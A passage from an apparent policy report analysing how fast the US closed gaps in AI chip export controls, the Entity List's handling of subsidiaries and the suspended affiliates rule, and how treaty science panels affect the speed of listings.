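The need for surprise can justify imposing a rule before taking comments, but it doesn't justify leaving those comments unanswered for a year. Congress could still let interim final rules take effect immediately and have each one expire unless BIS responds to the main objections within, say, nine months. Evaders would get no extra warning, and BIS would have a reason to correct its mistakes. However, an understaffed BIS might miss the deadline and let a useful control lapse.

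## How fast has the United States closed gaps in its AI chip controls?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from obtaining the chips that companies use to train the most capable AI models. BIS can change these controls without first taking public comments, but the time it has taken to close gaps has varied widely. BIS took about a year to restrict chips that Nvidia had redesigned to escape the first rule. It took more than two years to restrict the renting of chips in other countries, which it had warned about before the press documented the practice in detail.

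### The 2022 threshold and the A800

The first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to send a chip to China only if the chip scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The control list entry for these chips took effect on 21 October 2022, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

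Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the rule was based on the assumption that AI capability depends on both the power of each chip and the ability to connect many of them.

The thresholds were almost exactly at the specifications of Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip that scored 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. Because the rule applied only to chips that met both thresholds, Nvidia could avoid it by lowering just one of the two figures. By early November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which kept the A100's computing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it added the H800, a version of the newer H100 with the data rate cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

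The slower connection was a modest handicap. BIS later judged that these chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to The Republic of Agora (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, its leading model of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers wrote software that kept the chips calculating while data was in transit.

### The 2023 rule and its arithmetic

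BIS released a replacement, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), on 17 October 2023. It dropped the interconnect test and relied on two other measures.

The first is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP (624 × 8), so a manufacturer can't lower the score by quoting the speed at a different precision.

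A limit on TPP alone would have left a gap, because a designer could have split one large chip into several small ones, each with a TPP of 2,400, and let the customer connect them. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6.0, which is high enough to need a licence.

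Under the new rule, a data-centre chip needed a licence for China if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping chips that fell below those thresholds but had either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The table applies these measures to Nvidia's published speeds.

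| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Interconnect (GB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 |

The 2023 rule required a licence for the A800 and H800 because their slower connections no longer exempted them. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after that rule, did not even require notification. Its TPP was 32 points below 2,400, and its density was below 3.2. Exporters would have had to notify BIS if its TPP had been 1.4% higher.

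The closure time for the A800 was 375 days, from 7 November 2022, when the chip became public, to 17 November 2023, when the new rule took effect. BIS shortened this to 350 days for Nvidia by ordering it to apply the main restrictions from 23 October, but 344 days had passed by the time BIS released the rule's text. BIS could have caught the A800 and H800 much sooner by just deleting the interconnect test. That would have left the small-chip gap open, so some of the extra time probably went into a better rule.

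Rhodium Group's *All In* noted that a chipmaker selling in the notification band had to consider the risk that BIS would move the threshold again after seeing how industry responded. That risk might deter a cautious company from designing chips just under a threshold, but it did not deter Nvidia.

### The H20 and the reversal of policy

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing power but faster memory, which transfers about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with the H100's 3,350. Memory speed often matters more than computing power for running a trained model to answer users' questions. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them, and neither TPP nor performance density took memory speed into account.

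Nvidia's distributors began taking orders for the H20 around February 2024. The United States closed this gap about 14 months later, on 9 April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect speed. BIS did not have to publish a new threshold, because it can tell a company directly that a product needs a licence. This kind of order takes effect immediately, but it binds only the company that receives it, and other manufacturers may not know what the new limit is.

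The restriction lasted about three months in practice. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences. The government issued the first ones in August, when President Trump announced the 15% payment. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has the H100's computing power and faster memory. BIS (2026) changed its licensing policy 38 days later. In the January rule, it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS had again set a threshold to fit existing products, this time to loosen the controls on them.

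Sellers must certify that American customers have sufficient supply, submit the chips to independent testing in the United States, and check who will use them, including remotely, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. This policy on direct sales appears to have remained in place in December 2026, since Morrison Foerster does not list it among the main changes in the November rule. A Chinese company could therefore apply to import a chip with nearly seven times the TPP of the one BIS had blocked in April 2025.

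### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company that can't import a chip can still send its data to a foreign data centre and pay to use chips there. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power in this way was not an export. It also reasoned that a foreigner could use a program on an American server without an export taking place, as long as they could not download it or obtain its code, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. This approach made sense when the main concern was sensitive goods and information crossing a border, but it makes less sense for AI training, where the customer wants the result of the calculation and has little need to possess the chip.

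The 2023 rule made renting chips more attractive to Chinese companies. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company receives them in another country, according to Mondaq. A Chinese company could no longer easily fill its own data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips, but it could rent chips in a data centre that someone else owned.

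BIS saw the risk early and, when it released the 2023 rule, asked the public how it should deal with Chinese customers' use of cloud computing. In August 2024 Reuters reported that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services in tender documents. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained a model on rented Nvidia servers.

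Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. The older rules generally allowed companies to rent out the chips from Malaysia, but not to move them to China without a licence.

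In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes the bill partly to a perceived gap in BIS's legal powers. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill. In the end, BIS acted under the existing 2018 Act.

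### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS had already written one rule that might have narrowed the gap. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, divided the world into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips without a licence, most other countries could expect approval within limits, and China and similar destinations could expect refusal. The rule was also meant to restrict Chinese access to computing power in offshore data centres, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. The rule added the first control on the weights of certain advanced AI models, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

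The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date. Commerce called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to GAO. Chip companies and several partner governments had protested, with some reason, because the rule would have limited sales to many countries to stop diversion to a few.

Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes the guidance BIS issued the same day on diversion and on chips used to train AI models. Guidance can warn companies about existing law, but it can't replace a licensing system. If BIS had enforced the Diffusion Rule from May 2025, it might have restricted offshore renting about nine months after the Reuters report, but the gap stayed open for another 18 months.

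BIS could have deleted the unenforced rule with a short notice, but it also planned to issue a replacement. A year after the announcement, GAO found that BIS had not taken the steps needed to rescind the rule.

Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the new administration kept many of the rule's security and customer-checking conditions but applied them through individual deals, including with Middle Eastern countries. This let officials adapt the conditions to each buyer, but other companies could not read them in advance the way they could read a published rule.

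BIS finally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, removing several licence exemptions and the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of its controls on chips made abroad with American technology, as well as an exemption for manufacturing.

### The November 2026 rule

The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent them out, rather than redefining renting as an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

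"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so a data centre can provide Chinese customers with up to 758 H100s, or about 95 eight-chip servers, before the new control applies. For Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is 333 chips.

A developer could train a large AI model with 758 chips. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800 hours to train V3, and the H800 has the same TPP as the H100. Running continuously, 758 H800s would provide that many hours in about five months, and 10,000 would provide them in about 12 days.

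BIS anticipated that operators might split a large cluster between buildings, so the limit also applies across "linked data centres", meaning sites that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a company rents 400 H100s to a Chinese customer at one site and 400 more at another. Each site is under the limit, but their combined 12.66 million TPP exceeds it, so the control applies if the sites are linked.

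The control also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre's owner buys chips for local customers and later decides to rent them to Chinese ones, that change of use can require a licence even if the owner was not involved in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster. Suppliers also cannot use the normal exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, so an American chip is still controlled when it is inside a foreign-made server.

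Data centres that were already providing more than the permitted amount have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those without one would "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests BIS has firmer authority over an operator's next shipment of chips than over the service the operator already provides. The grace period spares existing customers a sudden interruption, but it is also long enough to finish a substantial training run.

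A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS says these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

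### Objections and likely workarounds

*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore's government said it doesn't condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with American officials. Local data-centre companies could complain that they need a licence for chips that an American competitor in Singapore can import under the reporting exemption.

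Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the size of the limit and the method for combining sites. The firm also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals "contestable". Those claims could matter a great deal to operators that relied on the 2009 opinion, because BIS can penalise past violations even though it had told the public for years that providing computing power was not an export.

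The limit on linked sites does not stop a customer from renting from several unrelated ones. Ten separate data centres could each provide 700 H100s, or about 11.1 million TPP, without exceeding the limit. Training one large model across all ten would be slow and would probably make them count as linked. But the customer could run finished models, generate training data or test many small models without connecting the sites.

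Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the data-centre control. This avoids disrupting a large and fairly ordinary business, but the same chips can also train language models. An operator would have to examine its customers' workloads to tell the two uses apart, and some customers will refuse to allow this because their work is confidential.

Chinese customers could also rent through a company headquartered elsewhere, a problem that already affects the Entity List. Or they could move to data centres in countries outside the five, where suppliers need a new licence only if they know that a data centre will exceed the limit for restricted customers. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and Entity List designations. These threats might work on a small country that depends on exports to the United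 States, but the United States also wants many of these countries to keep buying American chips.

### Drafting, politics or detection?

The table compares the main gaps and includes a case in which the problem was who had ordered the chips. In October 2024 the press reported that the research firm TechInsights had found a chip made by Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, inside a processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List.

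| Gap | First detailed public evidence | Main control took effect | Approximate closure time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A800 and H800 | November 2022 | November 2023 | 12 months |
| H20 | February 2024 | April 2025, relaxed that July | 14 months |
| Chips made by TSMC for concealed customers | October 2024 | January 2025 | 3 months |
| Chips rented abroad | August 2024 | November 2026 | 27 months |

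Detection was slow only in the TSMC case. The government ordered TSMC to stop some shipments about three weeks after investigators found the chip, and BIS published new customer-checking rules in January. Nvidia sold the A800 and the H20 openly, so nobody had to discover them. BIS had published its concern about cloud computing ten months before the Reuters report, and the closure time for rented chips is 37 months if counted from that warning.

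Drafting explains part of the delay over the A800, since BIS had to design a new measure that companies could calculate and that would be harder to evade. Drafting is a weaker explanation for the delay over the rental gap. The November 2026 rule is 132 pages long, and defining linked data centres must have taken some work, but three years is a long time to write it. BIS also doubted whether it had the legal authority to act, although it eventually found a way to do so without new legislation.

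Politics had a larger effect on the rental rule. According to TechSpot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of blocking action that several agencies had sought for months on Megaspeed and chip exports. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Wall Street Journal that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". McGuire inferred this from BIS's statement that others had written the text, but Bessent's account supports the inference.

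Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Megaspeed scandal. Shortly before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Officials had probably prepared much of the text earlier, and the scandal made further delay harder to defend.

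Political decisions also explain the quickest changes. BIS took 38 days to turn Trump's announcement on the H200 into a licensing policy, about a tenth of the time it took to restrict the A800. A rule that relaxes a control is easier to draft because nobody is trying to design around it.

Detection will probably matter more under the new rule. Nvidia had to publish the A800's specifications to sell it, but a data centre has no commercial reason to publish its customers' names, their parent companies or how many chips each customer uses.

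## Can the Entity List keep up with shell companies and subsidiaries?

BIS can add a company to the Entity List within weeks, but its owners can often register a new one faster. Exports to a listed organisation need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. For most of the list's history, a listing covered the named company and its branches but not its subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended that rule six weeks later as part of a trade deal with China, and it was still suspended in early December 2026.

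### How BIS adds a name

BIS created the list in 1997 for organisations linked to nuclear proliferation and later widened it to cover other threats to national security and foreign policy. The End-User Review Committee decides which names go on it. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* gives the procedure:

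1. Any member can propose a name.
2. The committee votes within 30 days of receiving the proposal, unless all members agree to wait.
3. A majority can add an organisation. Removing or changing an entry requires a unanimous vote.
4. A member that disagrees with the result can appeal to two more senior bodies and then to the President.
5. BIS publishes the addition without any further review by other agencies. It can take effect immediately because export rules are exempt from notice and comment.

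If all five departments vote, it takes three votes to add a company to the Entity List and all five to remove it, though a more senior body can overrule a department that blocks a removal.

The 30-day limit applies only to the vote. Before that, officials need "specific and articulable facts" linking the organisation to a threat, and there is no deadline for finding them.

### Why a list of names is easy to escape

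Until September 2025, BIS used a "legally distinct" standard, under which it had to list subsidiaries separately because they are separate companies. A listing did cover a company's branches, even those that traded under other names, because a branch is legally part of the company. Exporters selling to an unlisted subsidiary still needed a licence if they had information that the goods were meant for its listed parent, but the subsidiary had little reason to tell them.

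A listed company could therefore buy through an existing subsidiary or set up a new one. Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the “50%Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule”* describes firms relying on an overseas subsidiary being unlisted even though its parent was listed. Changing a company's name gave weaker protection because the restrictions still applied to the same legal person, but an exporter who searched the list for the new name would not find the company.

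BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur Group on 2 March 2023 but didn't list six of its subsidiaries until 25 March 2025, almost 25 months later. In the meantime, American suppliers could legally sell those subsidiaries anything that didn't need a licence for some other reason.

On the same day, BIS listed another server maker, Nettrix. The New York Times had reported in August 2024 that former executives of Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer company, founded Nettrix about six months after BIS listed Sugon in June 2019. BIS listed Nettrix less than eight months after the report, but by then the company had been in business for about five years.

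Even when BIS lists a subsidiary along with its parent, it can miss others further down. In 2025 it listed Shanghai Suochen, which makes engineering software, and one of its direct subsidiaries. Kharon, which sells data on corporate ownership, found that several unlisted companies one level below had dealt for years with military customers, including the Chinese army. Huawei, which BIS first listed in 2019, still had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries outside the restrictions in the summer of 2025, according to The Wire China.

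### The affiliates rule

On 29 September 2025 BIS adopted an ownership test in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the affiliates rule. It applies Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. BIS applied the same test to its list of military end users and to some people and companies under Treasury sanctions.

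To see how the test works, suppose BIS has listed two companies, A and B. The table shows five unlisted foreign companies connected to them.

| Company | Owners | A and B's economic share | Does the rule cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | A 30%, B 25%, unlisted investors 45% | 55% | Yes |
| D | C 50%, unlisted investors 50% | 27.5% | Yes |
| E | D 50%, unlisted investors 50% | 13.75% | Yes |
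| F | A 49%, an unlisted investor 51% | 49% | No |
| G | Former managers of A 100% | 0% | No |

A and B together own more than half of C, so the rule covers C. BIS then treats C as if it were listed and counts C's entire 50% stake in D. It counts D's stake in E the same way. Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's blog, calls this the "light switch" principle. The result here is odd, because the rule covers E, in which A and B have an economic share of less than 14%, but not F, in which A has 49%.

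A may still control F by choosing its directors or supplying technology F can't do without, and G's owners may do what A asks. BIS calls a large minority stake or shared board members a "red flag", so an exporter has to investigate further before shipping. If the exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but can't find out how much, it generally needs a licence. In other cases, BIS has to list F or G by name, as it did before the rule. The affiliates rule probably wouldn't have covered Nettrix just because of its founders' past jobs.

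BIS asked the public whether the threshold should be lower than 50%. A 25% threshold would cover F, but A could sell shares until it held 24%, much as the laser maker in the earlier example could move below a new power limit. Selling shares would at least require A to give up profits and perhaps some control.

When a company's listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply to it. In BIS's example, one listed company owns 35% of a customer and another owns 15%. If BIS normally refuses licences for one owner and decides case by case for the other, it will normally refuse them for the customer, whichever owner has the larger stake.

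### The Treasury's older rule

The Treasury has long used a 50% ownership test for its main sanctions list. Its sanctions freeze the property of listed people and companies and prohibit Americans from almost all dealings with them. The Entity List restricts only items covered by US export law, but it also applies to foreign sellers. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* explains that an item covered by that law usually stays covered each time it changes hands, in any country.

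The two tests also add up ownership differently. The Treasury generally combines owners' stakes only if the owners are under the same type of sanctions, according to Cleary Trade Watch. BIS combines stakes across its own two lists and the Treasury sanctions it has chosen to include, but it leaves out many related lists. For instance, a company wholly owned by a firm on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is outside the affiliates rule unless that firm is also on a list that BIS counts, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025).

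BIS argued that exporters should find the new rule easier to follow because they already check ownership for the Treasury. That is partly true, since many have the software and staff. But the rule required them to look for owners on the Entity List as well as those under Treasury sanctions. The Sun Malaysia put the number of parties on the Entity List at about 3,400.

### How many companies the rule covers

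BIS did not estimate how many companies the rule would cover. The most specific figure comes from WireScreen (2025), which sells data on Chinese companies and counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities. That would be over 15 times the roughly 1,300 China-related parties already on the Entity List. WireScreen included companies that had closed or lost their registration, so the number able to buy anything is smaller. It also found that only about a third of listed companies had an active subsidiary above the 50% threshold.

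Kharon's earlier analysis found that most of the affected subsidiaries were in China or Russia, with thousands more elsewhere, including in Western and Asian financial centres. Both companies sell the kind of screening the rule would require, so they have a reason to prefer large numbers. However, the Huawei count suggests that the gap was real.

BIS expected the rule to produce only 245 more licence applications a year. That estimate could be consistent with WireScreen's count, because many subsidiaries probably never buy American goods, and suppliers may drop a customer rather than apply for a licence they expect BIS to refuse.

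### Who has to check ownership

BIS mainly argued that it could not keep up by adding names to the list. It had often published new rules to list companies' subsidiaries, but those companies could then create more. Under the affiliates rule, restrictions apply to a new majority-owned subsidiary from the day it is created. This closes the loophole immediately, at least on paper, and BIS can spend its time on harder cases.

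The affiliates rule leaves exporters to find the subsidiaries. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* calls their duty to investigate customers' ownership "eye-popping". The government's combined screening list, which exporters search for restricted names, would no longer be complete. An exporter who sells to a covered subsidiary without knowing who owns it can still face a penalty, although BIS considers the lack of knowledge when setting the amount.

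BIS conceded that checking ownership would take more time and money, especially when the listed owner is a private company. It suggested using commercial screening services and said it might publish guidance on particular companies. A large chipmaker can afford such services, but a small manufacturer selling through distributors may have no practical way to trace a customer's owners through several countries.

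Someone has to check who owns a customer, and a seller can do this more easily than BIS. The seller can ask for ownership records and refuse to ship without them, while BIS would have to find the customer first. But BIS could publish the names of subsidiaries it has already identified and make clear that the list is incomplete. This would save thousands of exporters from repeating the same research.

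The rule also lets a subsidiary ask the committee for an exemption by showing that it is unlikely to pass goods to its listed owner. BIS expected about 35 such requests a year.

### A trade for rare earths

Ten days after BIS issued the rule, China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, metals used in products such as magnets and electronics. China mines about 70% of the world's supply and refines about 90%, according to Kharon (2025). The controls threatened manufacturers in many countries. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and each side agreed to suspend its new measure for a year.

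Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States was suspending the affiliates rule "in return for" the suspension of China's rare-earth licensing. China's commerce ministry also listed the two suspensions together. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the American account of the wider deal that included them.

| | United States | China |
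| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Suspended the affiliates rule and measures against Chinese shipping for a year; cut tariffs related to fentanyl by 10 percentage points | Suspended its October rare-earth controls; suspended retaliatory tariffs and measures against US companies; agreed to buy at least 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years |
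| November 2026 | Extended both suspensions and 178 tariff exemptions for Chinese goods by two months | Extended its suspension of the rare-earth controls, a 24% tariff, port fees and restrictions on 27 US organisations by two months |

The affiliates rule was in force for 42 days. Some exporters never had to comply with its licence requirement, because BIS had given them a temporary 60-day licence. That licence covered sales to affiliates in certain partner countries and to many joint ventures with companies from those countries or the United States.

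BIS's first suspension notice (Federal Register, 2025) set the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. In September 2026, negotiators meeting in New York and Washington agreed to extend the whole arrangement to 10 January 2027 (Li, 2026, *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*). BIS extended its suspension on 9 November, and China announced its own extensions the same day (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*), including the one for rare earths (AsiaOne, 2026, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*).

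The two presidents met again later in November. China had separately suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and on 24 November it extended that suspension to 27 January 2027. It kept its ban on sales to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). As of 5 December, there was no sign of a further change to the affiliates rule, which is due to return after 10 January unless BIS extends the rule's suspension again.

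### Easy to issue, easy to suspend

The government could trade away the affiliates rule so easily because it had issued the rule alone and could suspend it without a vote in Congress or agreement from allies. A party to the Montreal Protocol could not trade away an adjustment in the same way, because it would remain bound until the parties jointly changed the adjustment.

The committee must vote unanimously to remove a company from the Entity List, but this requirement applies only to individual entries. BIS suspended the affiliates rule by changing its regulations, which lifted restrictions on thousands of companies with listed parents without a unanimous vote.

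The trade can reasonably be defended because American manufacturers needed rare earths and could not replace Chinese supplies quickly, while BIS could still list the most worrying subsidiaries by name. If Congress had written the 50% test into law, the President would have had less to offer. The pause also gave companies time to improve their screening, as Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* (2025) advised.

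However, each extension gives companies less reason to spend money on preparing for the rule. China may also have learned from the deal that it can get an export control suspended by restricting something the United States needs. If so, BIS's power to act quickly will be less useful against China than against countries that can't retaliate in the same way.

Despite the suspension, BIS has used ownership in narrower rules. Its November 2026 controls on renting chips abroad, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), require data centres and chip suppliers to check whether anyone in China or certain other countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The checks also cover control without majority ownership, which the affiliates rule treats only as a red flag.

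## Do standing scientific panels make list updates faster?

The officials who run the Entity List can act on their own findings. Treaties on chemicals and drugs rely instead on standing scientific panels, which advise governments but do not make the final decision. A panel can speed up a listing if it can raise a problem itself and governments then have to respond. But a panel's review takes time, and in some cases it has taken longer than the governments' decision.

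The table compares six panels by whether they can start a listing, whether the political body must then decide, and whether it faces a deadline.

| Panel | Can it start a listing? | Must the political body decide? | Deadline for deciding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol assessment panels | No | No, but the parties must review their controls at least every four years | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention's Scientific Advisory Board | No | No | None |
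| Stockholm Convention's review committee | No, a government must nominate the chemical | Yes | None |
| World Health Organization (WHO) drug committee | Yes, through WHO | It normally votes, but can postpone | None |
| EU AI Act's scientific panel | No, but it can issue an alert about an AI model | The Commission's AI Office must respond | Two weeks |
| UN scientific panel on AI | No, there is no list | No | None |

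### The Montreal Protocol's regular reviews

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol has required reviews since 1990. At least a year before each one, the parties convene expert panels, which have a year to report. One panel studies the ozone layer, and another studies the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment. A third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, studies what industries could use instead of the controlled chemicals.

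The panels cannot propose adjustments, but the parties must base adjustments on the panels' assessments. Because these assessments are regular, the evidence is often ready when a government wants to act. In its 2006 assessment, the scientific panel calculated how much an earlier end to HCFCs would benefit the ozone layer. It had done this work before governments submitted their proposals, so it probably did not delay the 2007 adjustment.

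Many members of the technology panel and its committees work for companies that make or use the chemicals. This gives them a conflict of interest, but they also know which substitutes work. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out halons in developed countries by 2000. Fire-protection specialists on the halon committee then helped show that users could stop buying new halon much sooner, partly by recycling what they had. In 1992 the parties moved the date to 1994.

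### Advice without a right to propose

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board consists of 25 independent experts who advise the Director-General. In 2018 it answered a request for advice on new nerve agents in about two months. That was a small part of the 27 months between the Salisbury attack and the date the Novichok entries became binding. The board then had to wait for a government to propose the change.

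Letting the board propose entries itself might have saved the three months between its advice and the sponsors' proposal. It probably wouldn't have helped in 2011, when the board considered Novichoks, because the governments that knew most about them had no duty to share their information.

### Five years to list one pesticide

The Stockholm Convention restricts persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living things and travel long distances. The treaty began with 12 pollutants and now has 186 parties, which established a review committee in 2005, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). The committee has 31 members, whom governments nominate as experts. It reviews each chemical in three stages:

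1. **Screening.** The committee checks the nomination against criteria in the treaty. One test of persistence, for example, is a half-life of more than two months in water or six months in soil.
2. **Risk profile.** It decides whether the chemical's spread is likely to cause enough harm to justify global action.
3. **Risk management evaluation.** It compares possible controls, including their social and economic effects, and decides whether to recommend a listing.

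The conference of all the parties must then decide whether to list the chemical, taking "due account" of the recommendation.

The EU nominated chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that can harm the nervous system, in 2021. It passed screening in January 2022. The committee could not agree on the risk profile that September and adopted it only in October 2023. The committee recommended listing in September 2024, and the conference agreed at its meeting of 28 April to 9 May 2025. The listing was due to take effect on 9 October 2026, a year after the formal notice to the parties, according to COLEAD's *Chlorpyrifos addition to the Stockholm Convention*.

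| Stage | Approximate time |
| --- | --- |
| Nomination to the committee's recommendation | 3 years |
| Recommendation to the conference's decision | 7 months |
| Decision to formal notice | 5 months |
| Formal notice to binding rule | 12 months |

The scientific review took more than half of the total time, partly because the committee meets once a year and each stage normally needs its own meeting. The committee's failure to agree in 2022 probably did not delay the listing, because the conference meets only every two years. Agreement in 2022 would have allowed a recommendation in October 2023, but the conference had met in May 2023 and did not meet again until 2025.

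By late 2025, the conference had listed all 22 pollutants that the committee had recommended, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025). This record overstates the committee's influence, because members may avoid recommending chemicals that governments would reject, and the parties can weaken a listing by adding exemptions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) reported that every recommendation for a new listing at the committee's September 2024 meeting involved a discussion of exemptions.

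The committee recommended seven exemptions for chlorpyrifos. The conference granted 22 without asking the committee to review the additions, according to *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025), an account by the campaign group Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network. Negotiators already had a UNEP draft decision (2025), dated 30 April, that referred to the committee's risk profile and evaluation. Countries requested more exemptions on 2 May, including Russia for rapeseed and Costa Rica for pineapples, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*. India's pesticide manufacturers had campaigned against the listing with their government's support. In AgriBusiness Global's *India*, the industry presents the resulting five-year exemption as a success.

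The listing also binds parties at different times. It binds most of them automatically unless they opt out, but some, including India and China, have declared that each new listing will bind them only when they ratify it. In October 2020 India's cabinet approved ratification for seven chemicals, some of which the conference had listed in 2009.

The voting rule can matter more than the panel. The Rotterdam Convention, a related treaty, requires exporters to obtain an importing country's consent before shipping listed chemicals. Its experts recommended listing chrysotile, the most common form of asbestos, but listing requires consensus, and a few governments have blocked it since 2006. The Stockholm parties can list a chemical by a three-quarters vote if they fail to reach consensus. They first used such a vote in 2015, when India opposed listing the wood preservative pentachlorophenol.

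### When the drug panel was slower than the vote

Under the UN drug treaties of 1961 and 1971, either a government or WHO can start the process of controlling a drug. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence reviews the evidence on harm, addiction and medical use. WHO then sends a recommendation to the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, whose 53 member governments vote on it.

WHO's right to start a listing did not help much with mephedrone, a stimulant that became popular in Europe around 2009. Britain banned it in April 2010. The WHO committee did not meet between 2006 and 2012, partly because it lacked money, and it did not recommend international control of mephedrone until June 2014. The Commission agreed nine months later, in March 2015, and governments then had another 180 days after formal notice under the 1971 treaty.

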